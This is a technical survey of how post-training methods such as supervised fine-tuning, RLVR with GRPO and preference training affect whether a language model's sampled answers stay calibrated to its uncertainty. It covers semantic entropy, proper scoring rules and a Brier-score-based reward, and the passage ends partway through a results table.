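# Training objectives that make a language model's sampled answers reflect its uncertainty

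## What it means for sampled answers to match a model's uncertainty

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different text each time. The answers to an easy question usually agree in substance, while the answers to a hard one may give, for example, four different dates. If the disagreement grows in proportion to the model's chance of being wrong, users can measure it by repeating the question and use it to decide when to distrust an answer.

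Training does not always preserve this match. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. Much post-training rewards one best answer, and a model trained that way tends to repeat it. Researchers have proposed objectives that preserve or restore disagreement among sampled answers, and many of these borrow from a theory that statisticians first developed to judge weather forecasts.

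### From sampled texts to an answer distribution

Treating each wording as a different answer overstates disagreement among samples, because one answer can have many wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the outcomes, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and ln n when n outcomes share it equally. The entropy here is 0.94 if the three texts count separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one.

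The merged probabilities form the *answer distribution*, which gives the probability that a model's sampled answer to a question has each distinct meaning. Its *spread* is how widely the probability is divided among different answers. The usual measure of spread is *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the merged probabilities.

To merge answers with the same meaning, Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each one, read together with the question, logically implies the other. They use a small language-inference model to test this. When they checked 300 of its classifications by hand, it was right on 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report a question about the launch date of a television service where the inference model separated "1998"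 from "1 October 1998", which made the language model look uncertain. Whether that separation was an error depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

Researchers can estimate each group's probability from the model's own probabilities for the sampled texts or by counting how many samples fall in the group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) treats these as separate estimators and notes that counting works without access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues had to count for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when they ran their tests, and they found the two methods about equally good on other models.

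The original estimator averages the log-probability over the groups found. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that this would be correct only if the groups had turned up in proportion to their probability. Taken literally, the estimator gives the Paris example an entropy of 1.20 instead of 0.33, because it gives London the same weight as Paris. Weighting each group by its frequency fixes this.

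### Calibration and discrimination

Comparing an answer distribution with the facts requires reducing it to a single confidence number. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the share of the most common answer, so if seven samples in ten mean Paris, confidence is 0.7. They find that base models do well by this measure. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) use e raised to the power of minus the semantic entropy. This number is 1 when all samples agree and 1/n when they divide evenly among n answers. For a 70/30 split between two answers, it is 0.54, compared with 0.7 by the first method.

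*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model correctly answers 70% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correctly answered questions above wrongly answered ones. To see the difference, suppose a model answers 60 questions at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6, and gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%).

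The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of questions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here the gap is 0.15 for 60% of the questions and zero for the rest, so ECE is 0.09. Yu and colleagues compute it with ten confidence bins of equal width.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one, with ties counting one half. The example has 69 correctly answered and 31 wrongly answered questions, which make 2,139 pairs. The correctly answered question has higher confidence in 720 pairs and the two tie in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores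 0.5.

Relabeling the 0.9 group as 0.75 reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.58 because no strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts changes the ROC curve, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. Giving all 100 questions a confidence of 0.69 also makes ECE zero, but AUROC is then exactly 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust. Yu and colleagues warn of this case when they argue that low ECE alone is not enough.

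A low spread is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the actual outcomes.

### Proper scoring rules and a 70/30 example

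ECE makes a poor training target because a model can do well on it by giving every answer the same confidence. Proper scoring rules, which forecasters use, are a better choice. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

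The *Brier score* is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *log score* is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both are strictly proper. Written this way, they are penalties, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign and treat scores as rewards, which is also the natural convention in training.

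Suppose a large class of questions each has two candidate answers, A and B, and A is right for 70% of them and B for 30%. If the model has no information to tell the questions apart, it must answer A with the same probability x on all of them, and the best x depends on what the training rewards.

Suppose each sampled answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the model answers A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, its expected reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. This increases with x, so the best policy always answers A.

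Suppose instead that x itself is scored as the forecast probability that A is right. The Brier penalty is (1 − x)² when A is right and x² when B is. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which simplifies to (x − 0.7)² + 0.21. The expected reward is the negative of this, so it peaks at x = 0.7. The 0.21 remains whatever the forecast, because it comes from the unpredictability of the class. The expected log reward, 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x), also peaks at x = 0.7, where its slope, 0.7/x − 0.3/(1 − x), is zero.

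| Probability of answering A | Expected 0/1 reward | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The table also shows that matching lowers accuracy on single draws. A model that answers A 70% of the time is right on 58% of them, against 70% for a model that always answers A. Most of the later argument over these objectives is about this twelve-point gap. The gap disappears if the user takes the most common of many samples, since A is the most common answer at any x above one half. Dimitriadis and colleagues similarly note that the ordinary misclassification rate for forecasts is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so it scores 0.7 and 1 the same. The 0/1 reward on single draws is worse for calibration,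 because it favours 1 over 0.7.

The two strictly proper rules penalize certainty differently. Answering A every time scores 0.09 worse than the optimum under the Brier score and infinitely worse under the log score. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found it unacceptable how severely the log score treats tiny probabilities. With more than two answers, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses a form that makes the expected reward in the example 0.58 − 2(x − 0.7)², which also peaks at x = 0.7 but has twice the curvature.

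The example also shows why ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable. At x = 0.7, the most common answer has a share of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so calibration is perfect by the method of Nakkiran and colleagues. Yu and colleagues would compare a confidence of 0.54 with the average accuracy of all the samples, 0.58, and find a small gap. At x = 1, both methods give a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

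### How post-training changes the answer distribution

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues pretraining on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually example responses written by people or other models. Training raises the probability of each example, with the log score as the loss. Shao and colleagues explain that the log score is used almost exclusively because it is the only strictly proper rule that requires just the probability of the observed text. The Brier score requires the whole distribution, which covers far too many possible texts to compute. They avoided this problem by scoring each token separately, and tested the method on two LLaMA models with 52,000 example responses. In the 70/30 class, fine-tuning on correct answers has its optimum at x = 0.7. If the people who wrote the examples always chose A, the optimum moves to 1, because the log score fits the model to its examples whether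 or not they reflect the truth.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on questions with checkable answers. The model samples a response, and a program or a judge model compares the final answer with the correct one. A correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes rewarded responses more probable. This reward scheme gives the 0.3 + 0.4x case. Yu and colleagues note that a confident wrong guess gets the same reward as declining to answer.

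**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, introduced in 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a common way to carry out that training. It samples a group of rollouts per prompt and gives each one a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If five of eight rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.625, so each right rollout gets a credit of 0.375 and each wrong one gets −0.625. These credits are usually then divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts give the same answer, they earn the same reward, so every credit is zero and the correctness reward has no further effect on that question.

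On the 70/30 class, a plain update without the rescaling pushes x up by an average amount proportional to 0.4x(1 − x). This push shrinks as x approaches 1 but is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so nothing in the reward stops the drift at 0.7. *Collapse* is the concentration of the answer distribution on one answer during post-training. If it happens on every question, all confidences equal 1 and AUROC is 0.5.

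**Preference training** is used for tasks whose answers can't be checked. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers fit a reward model to these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Other versions, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A common assumption is that the difference between two responses' rewards determines the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters preferred A to B 70% of the time, A's reward would exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The reward model would then represent the 70/30 split, but a language model that only maximised this reward would still answer A every time.

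### Three reasons why answers vary

A model's answers may vary because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and got the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some samples and the wrong one, G12D, in others. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, detects them fairly well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, with ten samples per question, it reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data gives the same wrong answer every time, so its samples indicate high confidence.

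Answers may also vary because the outcome is random. Even a forecaster who knows everything about a weighted coin may be unable to do better than a 70/30 forecast. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric, but usage varies. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* classes semantic entropy as aleatoric, although in practice people use it to find gaps in a model's knowledge. Samples from one model cannot show which kind is present, since either can produce a 70/30 split. The scoring rules don't depend on the distinction, because the derivation above holds both for many questions that the model cannot tell apart and for one event with a 70% chance.

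Sampled answers can also vary because a question has several acceptable answers. Asked to name a French river, a model might answer the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône a third of the time each. Semantic entropy is then ln 3, or 1.10, and the confidence derived from it is 0.33, even though every answer is right. This spread doesn't reflect uncertainty, but an objective that scores answers against a single reference will penalise it as if it did. Yu and colleagues allow the reference to be a set of acceptable answers, which fixes how correctness is scored but doesn't lower the entropy.

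In the related case of ambiguous questions, one can at least separate the sources of uncertainty. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) samples answers from several models to several clarified versions of each ambiguous question in the AmbigQA dataset, and groups all the answers once so that the groups stay comparable. It then computes semantic entropy for one model on one clarification, for one model over all clarifications, and for all models together. The increase from the first figure to the second comes from the question's wording, and would remain even if the model knew the answer to every version.

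## Why base models' samples are calibrated and how post-training disturbs this

Pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, and the score doesn't depend on how often its sampled answers agree. Even so, Nakkiran and colleagues found that almost every base model they tested gives its most common answer about as often as that answer is right, when it answers without reasoning first. They also proposed an explanation for this match that suggests which kinds of training can break it.

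### The correction that a miscalibrated model leaves undone

A function B assigns each response to a question to one of K answer classes. Nakkiran and colleagues build it with a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which reduces a full-sentence response to its bare answer and then judges whether two bare answers mean the same thing. For mathematics, simple text processing is enough. The probability that the model being evaluated responds to question x with text z is p(z | x). The most probable class is k\*, and v is the total probability of the responses in that class, which serves as the model's confidence.

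Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. It could improve by multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. This lowers its confidence to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of wordings within each class. The expected log loss, excluding the part that depends on wording, falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. A model trained to a low loss should have no such correction left to make.

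Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let c be 1 if the true answer y falls in class k\* and 0 if it doesn't. For any model, any B and any distribution of questions and answers, the following two statements are equivalent:

1. E[c − v | v] = 0. At every level of confidence, accuracy equals confidence.
2. For every function τ that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1, E[−ln p(y | x)] ≤ E[−ln p_τ(y | x)]. Here p_τ is the model after multiplying the probability of each text in the top class by e^τ(v) and rescaling.

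The proof takes the slope of the loss with respect to the size of the correction, evaluated at zero. This slope is E[τ(v)(v − c)], which in the example is proportional to 0.7 − 0.6. A negative τ lowers the loss at levels of v where the model is overconfident, and a positive τ lowers it where the model is underconfident. The slope is zero for every τ only if confidence and accuracy agree at every level. Because the log loss is convex in the size of the correction, a zero slope also means that no larger correction helps.

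The result extends to any proper scoring rule and to models that are only approximately calibrated. It doesn't show that pretraining removes these corrections, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn. They cite partial theoretical support for this assumption, but it remains unproven. The possible gain is also small. In the example, ten points of overconfidence add only 0.023 to the log loss per question.

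Training practice makes the assumption somewhat plausible. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while classification error falls, even if held-out loss gets worse, and Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

The argument covers only the model's top answer. A model that is right 70% of the time when it gives its top answer 70% probability may still divide the other 30% badly among the remaining answers. Calibrating the whole distribution would require a separate correction for every possible division of probability among the classes, which is far too many to learn. The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about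 common misconceptions.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can't change the probability of a class directly, because it writes one token at a time. To lower its confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%, it has to adjust the probability of each possible first token according to the answer that token is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues show that, with the right information, the model can do this by multiplying each token's probability by 1 + (e^τ(v) − 1)g, where g is the probability that a response continuing from that token will end in the top class.

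In the example, e^τ(v) is 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", the top class is nearly certain, so g is about 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. "London" rules out the top class, so g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. "The" leaves g at 0.7, so the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" is 14% less probable, "London" is a third more probable, and "The" is unchanged. The model needs v before the first token and an updated g at each later one, so it must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers, but not which answer is correct.

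Nakkiran and colleagues reduce this to a testable condition: a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to state its distribution over answer classes from the question alone. They tested it on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and each of three response styles, they sampled 50 answers per question and trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, to produce the final answers directly. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the model's.

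Models that could predict their own answers were also well calibrated. Models that reasoned step by step before answering predicted their answers poorly, as did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The evidence for this condition is 15 data points from one family of models on one dataset, so it is weaker than the evidence for calibration itself. The test is practical because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

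### What over 650 evaluations found

In their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Besides GSM8K, they used OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions selected for difficulty). Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style, which was a word or phrase, a sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

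They drew 50 responses to each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset at temperature 1, where sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Fifty samples give a rough estimate for a single question (the standard error on a share of 0.7 is 0.065), but the calibration curves average over thousands of questions. They ran more than 650 evaluations across models, datasets and styles.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, whereas earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size. The new result suggests that a small model can be wrong much more often than a large one and still give each answer about as often as that answer is likely to be right.

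Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theorem gives a reason for this difference, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss, whereas the DPO loss is not a proper score for the answers. However, the theorem doesn't imply that DPO must produce miscalibration, only that there is no longer a reason to expect calibration. The comparison also covers only one line of models.

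Chain of thought made the base models underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, confidence is 0.6 even though the most common answer is almost certain to be correct. The same models were calibrated on the same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause. The calibration mechanism requires the model to be able to predict its answer beforehand, and a model that reaches its answer by reasoning can't do that. Post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

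### What RLVR does to the answers

Post-trained models from large developers have usually gone through several kinds of training, so comparing them with base models can't isolate the effect of RLVR. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after RLVR on mathematics problems. They drew 256 responses to each of 500 test problems and computed the entropy of the final answers.

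Average entropy fell after training at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the base model almost never solved. On problems that the base model often got right, answers agreed more mostly because more of them were correct. Of the 78 problems that the smaller base model solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, 65 were solved more than half the time after training. On problems that the base model rarely or never solved, accuracy barely changed while the answers became more alike, and agreement became a worse guide to correctness. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model often settles on a wrong answer to these problems.

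Their accuracy figures on the test problems show the same mixture:

| Model | One response correct | Most common of 256 correct | At least one of 256 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before RLVR | 60.6% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| 1.5B, after RLVR | 74.2% | 80.8% | 97.0% |
| 3B, before RLVR | 54.9% | 76.5% | 95.8% |
| 3B, after RLVR | 63.6% | 79.5% | 95.8% |

The gap between the first two columns comes from problems where the right answer is the most common one but does not appear in every sample, which is the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues saw in base models with chain of thought. RLVR narrows the gap from 11.4 to 6.6 points for the smaller model and from 21.6 to 15.9 for the larger. Some concentration of samples on one answer therefore improves calibration, but it also happens on problems where the model has no better answer to concentrate on.

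Kim and colleagues also argue that RLVR sacrifices the hardest problems. Of the 18 problems that the smaller base model solved one to four times in 256 samples, the trained model never solved three. This is weak evidence, because a problem with a true success rate of 2 in 256 would show no correct answer in a fresh set of 256 samples about 13% of the time, even without training. The fall in entropy is better evidence, although the smaller model's prompt format also changed between the measurements before and after training. All sampling used temperature 0.9 and only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, so the entropies are lower than those of the models' full distributions.

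Answers converge even on problems that rarely give a reward. At a success rate of 2 in 256, a GRPO group of eight rollouts contains a correct one about 6% of the time. The rest of the time, the problem contributes nothing to the update, but easier problems in the same batch still change the model's parameters.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives a reason why those changes would spread. Before choosing a token, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Tomihari found that the vectors for unrelated samples are quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction. An update that rewards a sampled token in one context therefore also makes it more likely in others. Sampled tokens tend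 to be ones that were already probable, so rewarding them sharpens the model's existing preferences. This is only one part of each update, and another part that is more specific to the context can counteract the effect.

### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for the link between lower entropy and worse calibration in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied only a bonus for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which rewards spread when positive and penalizes it when negative.

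Before training, the model generally assigned higher probability to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After ordinary GRPO, both probabilities rose and the gap between them narrowed. The negative bonus enlarged both changes, and the positive bonuses reduced them. Across the four bonus settings (−0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002), more collapsed models were also more overconfident.

Jin and colleagues call this a "potential correlation", but because they changed the bonus themselves, the result is stronger evidence than an observed association. The measurements are weaker, though. Entropy per token doesn't measure the spread of answers, since a model can vary its wording while always reaching the same answer. A smaller gap between average probabilities doesn't prove that confidence ranks responses less well, because the variation within each group may also have shrunk.

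Their other experiments suggest that collapse depends partly on the training setup. GRPO limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, and raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Less varied training data made the collapse worse. Training on mathematics also lowered the model's entropy on other prompts, though less than on mathematical ones, as one would expect if updates spread between contexts.

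Jin and colleagues also tried a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its level before training. Entropy then stayed near that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Accuracy can therefore improve without a loss of entropy, at least on that test. On a coding benchmark, however, lower entropy went with higher average scores during training. Unlike a reward built on a scoring rule, an entropy bonus rewards a spread-out distribution whether or not the model is uncertain, so it can prevent collapse without producing calibration.

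### Two earlier diagnoses

Researchers noticed that post-training affects calibration before RLVR became common. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the probabilities that models of up to 52 billion parameters gave to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. The large base models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options. The researchers did not expect calibration without listed options, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran and colleagues were able to find calibration in open-ended answers by grouping the answers by meaning.

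Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three evaluations. Temperature divides the model's scores for each token before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, a temperature of 2.5 turns probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 into 0.80 and 0.20. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that this RLHF had mostly sharpened the distribution by a similar amount everywhere. An earlier test of gender bias also suggested sharpening, because the RLHF model scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

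With two options, changing the temperature never changes which of two questions has the higher confidence, so the repair could succeed only because the RLHF model still ranked its answers usefully. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature could not undo, and the later RLVR results give reason to take this warning seriously. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all of its samples, a higher temperature can do little to recover other answers, and raising the temperature on every token of a long chain of thought would introduce errors into the reasoning. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues set out to test the 2022 repair, so it is unclear how well it would work on a model trained with RLVR.

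Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on example requests and responses, worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, and more so when another model had generated the examples. RLHF, by contrast, helped to maintain calibration. They measured expected calibration error on next-word prediction, on the first token of names in factual text and on multiple-choice questions.

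This seems to contradict the Mistral comparison, in which the supervised version stayed better calibrated and DPO harmed calibration. Part of the discrepancy comes from measurement. Zhu and colleagues looked at single tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues looked at the meaning of whole answers and caution that studies using different notions of confidence aren't directly comparable. The theory also allows for both results, because fine-tuning fits a model to its examples, and a set of synthetic responses may contain much less variety than the text and questions on which Zhu and colleagues tested it. Zhu and colleagues also studied RLHF, whereas the Mistral comparison used DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues treat it as well known that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions, citing Kadavath and colleagues among others, so the 2023 finding that RLHF preserves calibration is the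 outlier.

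## Rewarding a correct answer less the probability it was given

A 0/1 reward is the same for a right answer whether the model gives it half the time or every time, so it does nothing to stop training from pushing the model to certainty. The simplest fix is to subtract the probability that the model gives the answer. The reward for a sampled answer a is then c(a) − p(a), where c(a) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(a) is the probability that the model gives a. A right answer that the model gives 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.7, and one that it gives 95% of the time gets only 0.05. A wrong answer gets −p(a), so one that the model gives 95% of the time gets −0.95.

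### Why this reward follows the Brier score

In REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, each sampled answer becomes more probable in proportion to its reward, or less probable if the reward is negative. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. One sample then changes the parameters in the direction (c(a) − p(a))∇ln p(a). Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, work out the average of these changes in one line, which expands to four steps:

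1. The model samples a with probability p(a), so the average change is Σ p(a)(c(a) − p(a))∇ln p(a), summed over all answers.
2. Since ∇ln p(a) = ∇p(a)/p(a), the factor p(a) cancels and leaves Σ (c(a) − p(a))∇p(a).
3. The gradient of the squared difference (p(a) − c(a))² is 2(p(a) − c(a))∇p(a).
4. The average change is therefore −½∇Σ (p(a) − c(a))², which is half the negative gradient of the Brier score.

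Because the Brier score is strictly proper, this training settles on the calibrated answer distribution. In the class of questions where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that answers A with probability x gets an average reward of 0.7 − x for answering A and 0.3 − (1 − x) = x − 0.7 for answering B. When x is below 0.7, the average reward is positive for A and negative for B, so x rises. Above 0.7 the signs reverse and x falls. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of A, leaving out the learning rate, for this reward and for the 0/1 reward.

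| Probability of answering A | Average reward for A | Average reward for B | Change from c(a) − p(a) | Change from 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.084 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.036 | +0.036 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.29 | −0.006 | +0.004 |

The reward is much better at preserving spread than at restoring it. As the last row shows, the push back towards 0.7 is very small once the distribution has nearly collapsed, because the model almost never samples B. At x = 0.99, a group of eight rollouts contains a B only about 8% of the time, and at x = 1 it never does.

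The derivation also requires the training program to treat the reward as a constant when computing the gradient, even though the reward contains p(a). If the gradient passed through p(a) in the reward, training would maximize the average reward. On the 70/30 class the average reward is −0.7 + 2.4x − 2x², which peaks at x = 0.6, so the model would be underconfident. The average reward is also a poor measure of progress, because it is 0.02 at x = 0.6 and zero at the calibrated point, x = 0.7.

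The same four steps apply even if the answer is not a single token. If many responses lead to the same answer, p(a) is their total probability, and the update uses each response's own log-probability. The difficulty is finding p(a). When the model chooses from a fixed list of options, one pass gives p(a), but for free text it has to be estimated, for example as the share of other rollouts that reach the same answer.

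### Decision models trained on this reward

The reward has so far been used mainly in decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without generating text. TypeSafe says it trains its commercial decision model, Jev, with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but has not published the method. Anthony Maio's open reimplementation, eve-rlcd, uses the reward c(a) − p(a).

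The most careful test is in *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026). SanSi is a decision model with 1.4 billion parameters that applies the same layers up to eight times and outputs probabilities after each pass. Its standard training is supervised, with a loss that adds the log score and the Brier score of the option probabilities against the correct label on each of 12,800 items.

In the reinforcement learning version, Gan and colleagues used supervised training for the first 200 of 1,000 steps. After that, the model sampled 32 answers per question after each pass and received a reward of c(a) − p(a) for each, less the group's average reward. Because that average includes the sample itself, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by 31/32 but doesn't otherwise change it. On questions whose key evidence was missing, they set c to 1/K for each of the K options. On questions labeled by a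 crowd, they set it to the share of annotators who chose the answer. Any target frequency can be used in place of c, including one that a user specifies.

They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 10,027 decisions from 59 sources. ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with the reward, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with the supervised loss. Average accuracy was 71.7% against 72.0%, which is within the margin of error. AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was also nearly the same, at 0.793 and 0.795. When the evidence needed to answer a question was missing, the model trained with the reward gave a firm answer slightly more often, 21.6% of the time against 17.5% with the supervised loss.

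The difference in ECE has the same sign in all three seeds, but its average of 0.017 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between seeds (0.015 with the reward and 0.012 with supervision). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reward uses only the Brier score while the supervised loss also includes the log score. The mix of scores may explain part of the gap, since ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.104 when Gan and colleagues dropped the Brier term from the supervised loss. They did not report a supervised run with only the Brier score, which would settle this.

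With the reward, ECE was 0.035 on new questions from the training sources and 0.129 on harder or reworded versions of them. A proper score rewards calibration only on the training questions, so calibration on other questions depends on how well the model generalizes. Fitting a single temperature on labeled development data cut the supervised model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.026, a much larger improvement than changing the training signal produced.

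Antunes and colleagues, who build decision models for routing legal documents at the software company Softplan, use the identity to argue against reinforcement learning where the correct label is known, because minimizing the Brier score directly has the same optimum and avoids the noise from sampling. The reward is useful when a system learns only the outcome of the action it took. If a court letter sent to one of twenty offices comes back, the sender learns that this office was wrong but not which one was right. Computing the Brier score directly requires knowing the correct label, while c(a) − p(a) requires knowing only whether the sampled answer was correct, and its average is still correct.

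By this argument, SanSi did not need the reward, because every training item had a label. Gan and colleagues present SanSi as a demonstration that outcomes alone are enough after a short period of supervised training. The argument is weaker for models that reason before answering. The probability of an answer is then a sum over too many possible chains of thought to compute and differentiate directly, so sampling is hard to avoid.

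### How dividing by the standard deviation undoes a proper reward

A proper reward gives calibration only if the update follows its expected value. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the standard GRPO update does not. In its experiments, a model samples a forecast between 1% and 99% for a yes/no event, and its reward is the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The paper compares GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which subtracts a separately trained value model's prediction from each reward, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The paper also tests GRPO without the division.

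In the first experiment, a tiny model had to learn the rates of 20 categories of event from 10,000 simulated outcomes. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Its predictions were scored against laboratory results from CRISPR interference, which lowers the activity of chosen genes.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, simulated events | AUROC, CRISPR |
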